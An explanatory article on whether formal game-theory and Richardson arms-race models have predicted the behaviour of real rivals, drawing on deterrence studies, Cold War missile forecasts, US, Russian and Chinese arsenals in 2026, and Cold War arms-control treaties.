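# Have formal race and deterrence models predicted how real actors behaved?

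## How formal models make predictions and how to check them

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Since the 1950s, economists, political scientists and military planners have used it to model rivalries such as two states building up arms, a government threatening war to prevent an attack, laboratories chasing the same discovery, and firms pushing incompatible technical standards. Researchers now apply many of the same models to competition between AI companies, and between states that want to lead in AI. The models predict what rational rivals will do under stated conditions. Testing whether real rivals behaved that way requires evidence and a careful reading of what each model predicts.

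Game theory took shape with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, a survey of the theory's use in international relations, Zagare and Slantchev describe a first wave of work on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The mathematician John Nash then extended the theory to rivals who also share some interests, such as two states that both dread a war, and the economist Thomas Schelling applied that idea to nuclear strategy.

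### What a model needs before it predicts anything

A game is a model that lists the players, the choices open to each, and a number, called a payoff, for how much each player values each combination of choices. The modeller also has to specify what each player knows, including whether it knows the other side's payoffs. To get a prediction, the modeller must then add a solution rule, which picks out the combinations of choices that rational players could arrive at. The usual rule is equilibrium, which picks out combinations where no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

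A model's solution rule, which sets how players are assumed to reason, can matter as much as the payoffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells an example by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store has branches in twenty towns and may face a new competitor in each, one town after another. The store can fight each newcomer with aggressive prices, at some cost to itself, or accept the competition. In the last town, the store has no future competitors to deter, so it accepts the newcomer. Since everyone foresees this, a fight in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the prediction is twenty new shops and no price wars. Selten accepted this logic, but in the store's place he would have fought the early entrants, and he would have been very surprised if that had failed. The same description of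 players and payoffs therefore supports two opposite forecasts, depending on how far ahead the modeller thinks people reason.

### How one number changes the game

Take two states that each choose whether to arm or show restraint. Each table entry gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by restraint. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by restraint. Arming is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both arm and get 1 each, though mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, arming) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of its payoffs, which the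 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes as T > R > P > S, for the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

The game changes if the 5 falls to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because a lone arms build-up costs more than the advantage is worth. A state that expects restraint now prefers restraint, 3 against 2, while a state that expects the other to arm still prefers to arm, 1 against 0. This is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. It has two equilibria, one where both states restrain themselves and one where both arm, and trust decides the outcome. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and arming is worth 2*p* +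 (1 − *p*), so A should restrain when *p* is above one half.

Changing one payoff has changed the prediction from certain arming to possible peace, and nobody can observe that payoff directly. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, looked for evidence of it in survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and in public declarations from both sides. The results suggested what Plous called a "perceptual dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each superpower most wanted mutual disarmament but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. This evidence is weak, because stand-ins are a poor guide to what the Politburo wanted and senators may have had reasons to say they favoured disarmament. But missile counts alone can't distinguish the two dilemmas, because two stag-hunt players who each mistake the other for a prisoner's-dilemma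 player will both arm, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The remedy would differ, since reassurance could end a race caused by that mistake but would do nothing for a true prisoner's dilemma.

Swapping the 0 and the 1 in the original numbers makes mutual arming the worst result for both sides. The game is then chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does.

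| Game | Arm alone | Both restrain | Both arm | Restrain alone | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both arm |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both restrain, or both arm |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One arms and the other restrains, either way round |

Chicken is the natural model of a nuclear crisis, but it is a poor guide to who will back down. It has one equilibrium in which A yields and another in which B yields. As Zagare and Slantchev note, it also has a third, in which both sides randomise. With the payoffs above, each side then arms two times in three, so both arm and collide in four cases out of nine. The model is therefore consistent with either side yielding and with a catastrophe.

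### When rivals meet again

Most rivals face each other year after year, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side starts with restraint, will arm forever once the other has armed, and values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). A side that breaks the arrangement gets 5 once and 1 every year after, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Patient rivals can therefore cooperate out of self-interest, unless they know which round will be the last. In that case, Selten's backward reasoning applies and the only equilibrium is to arm throughout.

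In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an early test by having a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. In equilibrium both players defect in every round, but these players did not. Nash, who commented on a draft, replied that a hundred linked rounds make a different game from a single one, and that people could not be expected to reason backwards through all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his comments with anticipating several later branches of game theory. Nash had good reason for his reply, and theorists throughout the subject have answered other failed predictions in the same way, by arguing that the players were in a different game or could not do the calculations.

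Cooperation in repeated games depends on several conditions. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists reciprocity, a long "shadow of the future" (later rounds weigh heavily in today's choice), and the ability to tell cooperation from defection, since players can't punish a defection they don't notice.

### Levels, directions and mechanisms

These games yield three kinds of predictions, which require different evidence. A level prediction is a claim about which action actors will take or how much of something there will be, for instance that both states will arm. A directional prediction, which economists call a comparative static, is a claim that behaviour will move a certain way when one condition changes. A mechanism prediction is a claim about why actors behave as they do, and researchers check it against records of the actors' reasoning or other traces the cause should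 leave.

Directional predictions are often the most useful because they can hold even when the exact payoffs are unknown. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states are likelier to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting the other side, when they lose little by being exploited, when mutual cooperation has a high payoff and mutual conflict a low one, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The single-round prisoner's dilemma implies none of this, because arming is best whatever the other side is expected to do, and cutting the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 doesn't change that. Jervis's list makes sense once the game is repeated or the rivals are unsure which game they are in. In the repeated game above, raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 9 lifts the patience needed for restraint from one half to three quarters, so cooperation should become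 rarer, which can be tested against data.

Signorino and Tarar (2006), using data from two earlier studies of deterrence, showed that in a strategic model the chance of war need not move in only one direction as a condition that affects it increases. For example, war may be unlikely both when the defender is very weak, because it gives way without a fight, and when it is very strong, because nobody challenges it. War is then most likely in between, where challengers still come forward and defenders resist. A researcher who fits a line that can only slope one way might therefore reject a model that is true.

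### Fits made afterwards

Whether a theory came before the evidence also matters. Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means building a theory with the fact already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Many predictivists count old facts as predicted if the theorist didn't use them to build the theory. This helps researchers who study wars, because most of their evidence is old.

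One of the first military applications of game theory shows the weakness of fitting a model to events that have already happened. In 1954 O. G. Haywood examined two battles of the Second World War and concluded that the commanders' choices matched the solution of a zero-sum game. According to Zagare and Slantchev, Haywood took this as both support for the theory and an explanation of the battles. But Haywood knew how the battles had gone before writing down the options and payoffs, and two cases are very few. The match shows that the theory can describe the battles, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the theory to predict them.

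Multiple equilibria add to the problem. A stag hunt is consistent with both an arms race and a lasting peace. The only simple outcome it excludes is one side arming while the other continues to show restraint. The repeated prisoner's dilemma excludes even less. The folk theorem shows that, if players are patient enough, almost any pattern can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the worst the others can force on it. With the payoffs used here, that means an average above 1, so steady restraint qualifies, as do taking turns at arming and long truces broken by bursts of rivalry. Schelling proposed that real players settle on a "focal point", a prominent feature of the situation such as a river or a border. That may well be true, but critics objected that prominence is subjective and comes from outside the model. To make a prediction, an analyst has to identify the focal point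 before seeing the outcome.

A theorist can also explain away a failed prediction by revising the payoffs. If two players cooperate in what looked like a prisoner's dilemma, the theorist can say that they cared about each other or about keeping promises, and so were playing a different game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reply as correct, because payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about, but also reports the complaint that a theory with this freedom cannot be held to any prediction. Inferring the payoffs from the players' choices does not help, because the theory then predicts only that people do what they do. The sensible approach is to set the payoffs using other evidence, such as budgets, private papers or surveys like Plous's, before looking at the behaviour to be explained.

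### The crises that never happened

Data can be misleading even when a prediction is clear. One reason is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we observe are those that actors chose to enter, foreseeing the result. Deterrence is the standard example. In an invented case, two defenders each face 100 states that would attack a neighbour if nobody stood in the way. In each group, 90 are opportunists looking for an easy gain and 10 are determined. One defender's promise to fight is credible and the other's is doubtful.

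| | Credible defender | Doubtful defender |
|---|---|---|
| Potential attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Never start a crisis | 90 | 40 |
| Start a crisis | 10 | 60 |
| Back down when the defender repeats the threat | 2 | 42 |
| Attack | 8 | 18 |
| Success rate among visible crises | 20% | 70% |

The credible defender suffers fewer than half as many attacks as the doubtful one. But if a historian counts how crises ended, the credible defender's threats will appear to work only one time in five, compared with seven in ten for the doubtful defender. The count leaves out the credible threat's main effect, which was to deter 90 opportunists from starting a crisis at all. The doubtful defender's threats succeed more often because many of its crises involve opportunists, who are easy to turn back.

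*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) uses this reasoning to explain a disagreement over how often deterrence had succeeded. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises in which a defender threatened force to protect a third country. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same cases, accepted only ten as genuine deterrence encounters, and found at most two successes. They had excluded many cases because the threats did not look serious. Fearon argues that this filter should leave determined challengers in the sample and so lower the success rate. It follows that anything that discourages challenges in the first place, such as a firm alliance, should be associated with deterrence failure in the crises that still occur.

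Fearon wrote after both counts were published, so the agreement is an after-the-fact fit. Lebow and Stein had a rival explanation, that leaders under strong pressure to act ignore or misread warnings. Both accounts predict that threats will fail against determined challengers, so telling them apart requires looking at why particular threats worked or failed. In July 1914, according to his assistant's diary, the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg privately rated a war with Russia about as likely as Russia backing off. If the diary is reliable, Russian mobilisation failed to stop Germany because German leaders had already accepted the risk, and they believed the Russian signals when they came. In the 1903 dispute over Venezuela's debts, by contrast, Germany expected no American resistance, met a large American fleet in the Caribbean, and agreed to arbitration, although the American threat of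 war was less believable than Russia's. The comparison favours Fearon's explanation. The British case in 1914 is less clear. Until Britain declared war, German leaders went on doubting that it would fight. Fearon considers this partly reasonable given Britain's incentive to bluff, but a psychologist could just as well call it wishful thinking.

### Three questions for any model

A formal model can be checked by asking whether the predicted behaviour occurred, whether behaviour moved in the predicted direction when a condition changed, and whether the model did better than a simpler rival explanation. These questions apply to arms races, nuclear threats, research races and AI companies, and a model can pass one test and fail another. For example, the prisoner's dilemma might correctly predict arming but be wrong about what happens when the temptation to arm falls.

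Of these checks, comparing a model with a competing explanation is the easiest to skip. Two states that both arm have done what the prisoner's dilemma predicts, but they may have armed because each had generals and manufacturers who wanted bigger budgets, with little thought for the other side. A guess that next year will look like this year is also right about most rivalries most of the time, so correctly predicting a year in which nothing changed is little evidence for a model. Some modellers reply that they mean to explain, not forecast, but their explanations still have to do better than the alternatives. If pressure for bigger budgets explains arming, for example, a state should go on arming after its opponent has stopped.

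## Do rivals' arms spending and arsenals respond to each other?

Real governments choose how much to arm and revise the amount every year, whereas a prisoner's dilemma gives each state only two options. The standard model of that yearly process comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began it while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. It found a wide readership only in 1960, seven years after his death. Since then it has prompted much more statistical testing than the game-theory models of arms races, which tend to rely on historical illustrations, as Smith notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020).

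### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the arms of country A and *y* the arms of country B. Richardson wrote one equation for how fast each changes over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In A's equation, *ky* is the reaction term, so the more arms B has, the faster A adds its own. The term −*ax* is "fatigue", which slows A's buildup because of the cost of the arms it already has. The constant *g* is "grievance", a pressure to arm that would exist even if B had no weapons. A negative *g* stands for goodwill. The coefficients *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles in B's equation. The equations contain no payoffs or strategy, and Richardson called them a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

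The two countries stop adding arms when both rates of change are zero. They settle at such a point only if fatigue outweighs reaction, which means *ab* > *kl*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, *g* and *h* are both 10, and the two sides start with equal arms. The table shows how fast each side's arms change, first with weak reactions and then with strong ones.

| Arms each side has | Change per year if k = l = 0.5 | Change per year if k = l = 1.5 |
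|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 10 | +5 | +15 |
| 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 30 | −5 | +25 |
| 40 | −10 | +30 |

With weak reactions, *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, so the race is stable. Both sides settle at 20, and if something pushes them to 30, they drift back down. With strong reactions, *kl* is 2.25, and each increase provokes a larger one without limit. Richardson thought this could end in war, but Smith points out that it could equally end in bankruptcy.

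The model also predicts that when one side's grievance grows, both sides arm more, and this does not depend on the exact numbers. If A's grievance doubles from 10 to 20 in the stable case, perhaps because a more hostile government has come to power, A's arms rise from 20 to about 33. B's rise from 20 to about 27, although nothing inside B has changed. If B's reaction term were zero, B's arms would not change. A test of the model therefore has to show that B's arms rise in response to A's, not just that both arsenals grow at the same time.

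Richardson left much of the rest open. *x* can be spending, warships or warheads, and A can be a country or an alliance. Smith notes that *a* could measure economic exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia, or how fast a state moves towards a force it has already decided on. The equation looks the same in each case, so an analyst who estimates *a* from data cannot tell which of these it measures, or whether its size is sensible.

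### Spending before the First World War

Richardson applied the model to the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Between 1908 and 1914 the spending of both grew exponentially, as in the strong-reaction case above, and he took this as support for the model. He also noted that other wars had begun without an arms race.

The fit is weak evidence for two reasons. First, Richardson devised the equations after the war had begun, so they accommodated a known fact rather than predicting it. They also captured a common view of the war's cause. He cited Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, who wrote that armaments on one side must bring armaments on the other. Second, many processes produce exponential growth. The curves would have had the same shape if admirals and shipbuilders in each alliance had won a fixed percentage rise every year, regardless of what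 other countries did. Both alliances could also have been responding to a third country.

Stated policy is better evidence that a country was reacting to its rivals. Before the war, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which made the models' reaction term government policy. But this policy covered only one service of one country, and it doesn't show whether Germany's budget followed Britain's.

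### What the statistical tests found

To tell whether a country is reacting to its rival or continuing its own pattern, researchers test whether the rival's past spending or arsenal improves a forecast based on the country's own past. This test is hard to pass because a country's budget last year usually predicts this year's accurately.

Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, tested whether rivals' spending affected each other in twelve pairs of spending records that scholars commonly treated as arms races. In a majority of the pairs, each side's spending was independent of the other's. In the rest, the two sides did interact, but the data did not support the form of interaction that Richardson had proposed.

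Most statistical studies of the United States and the Soviet Union found that domestic forces explained nearly all of each side's arms purchases. Aboughoushe, in the 1992 dissertation *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, called this finding perplexing because, under standard deterrence theory, each side should match the other's nuclear forces. Defenders of the reaction model have several replies. The Soviet Union kept its defence budget secret, so Western researchers used estimates, and errors in these can hide a real relationship. Comparing the two military budgets requires an exchange rate, and Smith reports that results can change with the one chosen. A government may also respond to weapons it expects its rival to build, so its response comes before the rival's weapons and the test will miss the relationship or get the order backwards.

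Aboughoushe replied that researchers had used the wrong variable and left terms out of their models. On this view, states respond to particular weapons that threaten particular forces of their own, not to a rival's total budget. Aboughoushe built a model that added strategic choice and expectations to the reaction terms, and fitted it to yearly counts of nuclear warheads.

| Warheads counted | Years | Result |
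|---|---|---|
| On land-based intercontinental missiles | 1960–71 | Strong interaction, but unequal between the two sides |
| On submarines | 1972–87 | Action and reaction |
| All strategic warheads together | 1967–84 | No apparent interaction |

This defence is reasonable and would explain why studies of total spending find so little, but the evidence for it is thin. The three series have only twelve to eighteen yearly observations each, the model has more terms than Richardson's, and the researcher chose the years to match the period when each weapon mattered most. Smith points out that, in general, a regression tests the model together with the analyst's choices about measures, time lags and control variables, so a failure may be due to those choices. Analysts can also keep adjusting them until the result agrees with what they already believed.

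Richardson's model comes closest to succeeding with India and Pakistan. Smith, drawing on an earlier study with Paul Dunne, reports evidence of a fairly stable Richardson-type relationship between the two countries' military spending, measured in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. The relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. In another estimate, for 1972 to 2010, each country's spending still rose in response to the other's, with a positive grievance term for Pakistan and a negative one for India. The two results are hard to reconcile, since the second period runs well past the apparent break.

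China could explain a break, though. Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that Pakistan was developing missiles to deter an Indian conventional attack, while India was developing them mainly to strengthen its deterrent against China. If India is responding to China, an equation in which it responds only to Pakistan should no longer fit.

For Greece and Turkey, NATO allies with long-running disputes over Cyprus and the Aegean, the published results conflict. Some researchers have found that each country's military spending responds to the other's, some that only one country's does, and some that neither does. Smith warns that estimates of Richardson-type equations are sensitive to the measure of spending and the form of the equation, so this disagreement is roughly what one would expect. Across the literature as a whole, Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of this type.

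### The missile gap and Wohlstetter's audit

In the 1960s a more specific account of the arms race became popular among American critics of the Pentagon. It held that a state's planners can't be sure what a rival will build, so they assume something near the worst and build too much. The rival sees the result and does the same. If this is right, each state reacts to an exaggerated forecast of its rival's weapons, and those forecasts can be compared with what the rival later deployed.

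The missile gap was the leading example. In 1957 a secret White House panel under H. Rowan Gaither warned that the Soviet Union might have as many as 150 intercontinental missiles aimed at the United States by 1959. A former special assistant to President Eisenhower wrote in The New York Review of Books, during the debate over the SALT II arms treaty, that the Soviets had at most half a dozen by the end of 1960, and that those barely worked. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged this overestimate by boasting about his missiles.

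In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had done much of his work at RAND, tested whether the missile gap was typical. He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers he could find in the Defense Secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the forecast dates. He found 51 forecasts, most of which gave a low and a high figure.

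| Part of the forecast | Times out of 51 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure exceeded the real number | 0 | 0% |
| Midpoint exceeded the real number | 2 | 4% |
| High figure reached the real number | 9 | 18% |

In the other 42 cases, or 82 per cent, even the high figure was too low. The forecasts of land-based missiles also got worse over time. A forecast of the total can look accurate because most of the weapons already exist, so Wohlstetter separated out the silos that the Soviets had not yet started at the time of each forecast. The forecasts of those new silos averaged about a third of the true figure. Air Force intelligence, which had a reputation for alarm, started the decade with forecasts above both the official ones and the actual numbers, but within a few years its long-range forecasts were too low as well.

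Wohlstetter also disputed the missile gap itself. He pointed out that during the same years American analysts greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles the Soviets were aiming at Europe, and that by 1963 this error roughly cancelled out their overestimate of Soviet long-range missiles. American officials had misjudged Soviet priorities. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) gives a similar account, in which Soviet leaders, remembering the German invasion of 1941, worried first about threats from Central Europe, while Americans worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor.

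Wohlstetter's audit is strong evidence against the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet deployments, and it makes such overestimates an unlikely cause of American missile building after 1962. But the 51 forecasts came from the same few offices and concerned one Soviet build-up, so they share many errors and are weaker evidence than 51 independent tests would be. They also begin in 1962, just after officials had stopped believing in a missile gap, and Wohlstetter suspected that embarrassment over that mistake had pushed later estimates down.

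These figures also count only launchers and bombers and don't measure the quality of the weapons. The reply in The New York Review of Books concedes that American intelligence significantly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s. But it argues that exaggerating Soviet missile defences mattered more, because the Pentagon used those defences, which never became effective, to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The reply's author was hardly neutral, having advised Eisenhower against an early American missile-defence system. Still, American officials in the 1970s also overrated the ability of Soviet missiles to destroy American silos, so American estimates could be too low on the number of Soviet weapons and too high on their quality.

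Wohlstetter went too far in taking his results as evidence against the whole action-reaction account. He also showed that American strategic budgets had been falling, and that the total explosive power of the American stockpile had dropped to well under half its peak by 1972. These declines count against a spiral. But officials who stop adding missiles because they expect a small Soviet force are still reacting to their rival as they see it. Wohlstetter made the same point when he complained that the low forecasts had made American inaction seem reasonable.

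### What else could explain the build-up

A rival's weapons explain little of a country's arms spending, so domestic factors presumably explain more. Generals, manufacturers and local politicians press for bigger budgets, last year's programmes still need funding, and a government may be building towards a force size it chose years earlier.

The argument that the Soviet arms buildup had internal causes rests partly on interviews with former Soviet officials. A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that weapons numbers grew mainly because the defence industry needed stable production, but that the Soviets also responded to American advances in technology. Two secret American histories, by RAND in 1973 and for the Defense Secretary in 1981, had already found that the superpowers reacted to each other slowly and selectively. The 1981 history rejected all sweeping generalisations,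 including those about "inexorable Soviet designs", and described "complex patterns of mutual influence".

Much of this material now reaches readers through people with a stake in the argument. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) wrote *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute that is a party to the dispute over American nuclear policy. They set out to rebut critics of the American modernisation programme and relied heavily on interviews with former officials, several of whom had been responsible for the policies under discussion. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), whose *A Misleading Metaphor* summarises the two secret histories, work at the same institute and at two conservative think tanks, and argue that fear of an arms race should not hold back American forces. The histories they cite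 are real evidence, but the selection probably favours one side.

Trachtenberg and colleagues also dispute a narrower claim than Richardson's, that the United States leads and others follow, so American restraint would bring restraint elsewhere. They accept that the two sides' programmes interacted, and describe American policy as an effort to preserve deterrence against a Soviet build-up. In Richardson's terms that is a positive reaction by the United States, and his equations don't specify which side started.

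Their favourite piece of evidence is a remark about Soviet spending by Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Richardson's model can also produce this pattern, although it looks like the behaviour of a state driven by internal pressures. In the model, a country that is behind keeps building after its rival stops. Suppose that A freezes its arms at 20 in the stable example while B has only 5. B's arms are then growing at 15 a year, and they keep growing, ever more slowly, towards 20. The example cannot explain B going well past 20, however, and Wohlstetter reported that the Soviets passed the American total of land-based missiles and eventually had 50% more. A defender of the model can account for this by assuming a stronger Soviet reaction or a larger Soviet grievance, but needs a reason other than the missile count for doing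 so.

### American, Russian and Chinese forces today

China is now the best case for studying whether arsenals respond to each other, because its arsenal has changed most. The Pentagon estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 620 warheads. The American stockpile barely changed over those years, and Costlow and colleagues point out that it had shrunk by more than 80 per cent since the fall of the Berlin Wall. China kept a small force for decades while the American one was very large, then began to expand rapidly when the American one was far smaller. This timing does not fit a reaction to American warhead numbers. Costlow and colleagues attribute the change to a decision by Xi Jinping, which fits the dates but does not explain why he made it.

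Warhead counts may be the wrong measure here too. In a white paper, China's government accuses the United States of strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war and of blurring the line between missile defence and attack, and presents China's improvements as a response. Some analysts point to accurate American conventional missiles that could reach Chinese nuclear forces. Either development could have given China reason to want more warheads while the American count fell. The white paper is poor evidence of motive, since any government would prefer to blame its rival. According to Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, it neither acknowledges the build-up nor explains the reasoning behind it.

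The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) examined whether the United States, Russia and China were responding to one another. It found that their nuclear developments since the Cold War had largely had other motives, except possibly for shorter-range "theatre" weapons. This is a qualitative judgement. A statistical one isn't yet possible for China, because the Pentagon's published estimates give only about half a dozen data points for the country's recent expansion, far too few to tell whether it was reacting to rivals or following its own plan.

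American forecasts of China's arsenal have tended to be too high, the opposite of the error Wohlstetter found in forecasts of Soviet forces. Kristensen and colleagues recall that the Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020, more than twice the Pentagon's eventual figure for that year. Neither error set off an American build-up. The Pentagon now projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which appears to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, even though the Pentagon has reported slower production since. In February 2026, a State Department official told a United Nations conference that China might reach parity within four or five years, but Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will produce parity. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection the Pentagon has stopped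 repeating, would be less than half the present American stockpile.

It is harder to judge whether the United States is reacting to China, because until recently a treaty limited how it could react. New START capped the strategic warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and American officials say that any successor must include China, as Cook reports in *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (2026). That demand is a response to China's growing arsenal, though one made in negotiations and not yet in weapons. In July, Schneider's *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026), also published by the National Institute for Public Policy, noted that the United States had not acted to increase the number of warheads it deploys. The cap had been gone for only five months by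 then, which is too short a time for the lack of an increase to count against the reaction model.

In November the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* (Eyal, 2026) reports that all three are still upgrading and expanding their arsenals. An arms race would produce this simultaneous growth, but so would three separate programmes that happened to overlap. Russia may not be able to race for long. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, it can add warheads to missiles it has already deployed but will struggle to add launchers, and will try to avoid an expensive contest in numbers. In Richardson's equations, these constraints would appear as a large fatigue term.

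Chatham House (2026) takes the danger more seriously and warns that states could become locked into a nuclear race with several parties. There is some mathematical support for treating three countries differently from two. Suppose each country reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6 and has a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10. Any two of them alone would settle at 25. With all three, each faces a combined reaction of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the race grows without limit. A stable rivalry between two countries can therefore become unstable when a third joins, even if no country becomes more hostile. This result holds only if each country reacts to both of the others, which the evidence leaves in doubt.

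Time lags complicate any test. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to the equations and proves that, once the delay passes a critical length, two arsenals that would have settled down can instead rise and fall in cycles. The result is not tested against data, and it widens the range of behaviour that a Richardson-type model can fit. Real arms programmes do have long delays, though. Costlow and colleagues note that the US Navy will have spent 25 years developing and building its new Columbia-class missile submarines by the time the last one enters service in the 2040s. If the United States decided to build more submarines because of China's new silos, the decision would show up in budgets and shipyard orders long before it changed the number of warheads. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles would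 change that number much sooner.

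## Arms control and the prisoner's dilemma

The United States and the Soviet Union built weapons against each other for four decades, and for much of that time they also signed agreements to limit them. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, arming is better for each side whatever the other does, and signing an agreement doesn't change the payoffs. The model therefore predicts that rivals will either refuse to sign or sign and cheat.

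The first years of the nuclear age went roughly as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. In 1946 the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed at the United Nations. A few years later President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of many leading atomic scientists. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* (Downs, Moran and others, 2018), Truman could not be sure that Stalin would match any American restraint. That reason fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma the United States would have wanted the bomb even with a guarantee that Stalin would hold back, so doubts about Stalin would not have mattered.

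### Tit-for-tat and the speed of detection

Rivals who face each other every year can threaten to retaliate against cheating. The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a side starts with restraint and then copies what the other did the year before. If both sides have been following tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and A arms for a single year, it gains 2 that year because it gets 5 instead of 3. The next year B arms in reply while A returns to restraint, so A gets 0 instead of 3. After that both show restraint again. If A values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, it gains nothing overall from cheating when 3*d* ≥ 2, so *d* must be at least two thirds.

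A could also arm permanently, but would gain from that only when *d* is below one half, so the threshold for tit-for-tat is still two thirds. Tit-for-tat lets a cheat return to cooperation after one bad year, so it needs more patient players than the threat of permanent retaliation, for which one half was enough.

The calculation assumes that B notices and responds within a year. If B takes *n* years, A's loss of 3 arrives *n* years later and the condition becomes 3*dⁿ* ≥ 2.

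| Years before the other side responds | Smallest *d* that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.97 |

This predicts that states will more often limit weapons that are easy to see and slow to build than weapons that are easy to hide.

Mistakes are a further problem. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 2011) includes imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to calm an arms race. Under tit-for-tat, if B wrongly believes that A armed last year, B arms this year, A copies B next year, and the two take turns arming from then on. Each then gets 5 and 0 in alternate years, an average of 2.5 instead of 3.

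The threat itself is also flawed. Suppose A really has cheated once. If B retaliates, the same alternation begins, with B getting 5 first. If B forgives A, B gets 3 every year. Forgiving is worth more when *d* is above two thirds, so the patience that discourages cheating also discourages retaliation. Other strategies avoid this problem, for instance by requiring the cheater to accept a year of punishment before cooperation resumes.

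Downs describes the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the model of arms races that game theorists use most. It supports the advice that a state should show it will build enough to cancel any advantage its rival gains, and no more. Downs doubts that every arms race follows this logic, because the incentives have differed between races.

### The treaties of the Cold War

Each side monitored the superpowers' main early arms control agreements with its own satellites and other intelligence, and the later ones added inspectors.

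| Agreement | What it limited | Monitoring | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Each side's own | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Each side's own | Expired in 1977, though both sides went on observing it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers, bombers and multiple-warhead missiles | Each side's own | Never ratified; the United States dropped its limits in 1986 |
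| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles of intermediate range | Inspections as well | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range launchers and warheads | Inspections as well | Ran its full term, to 2009 |

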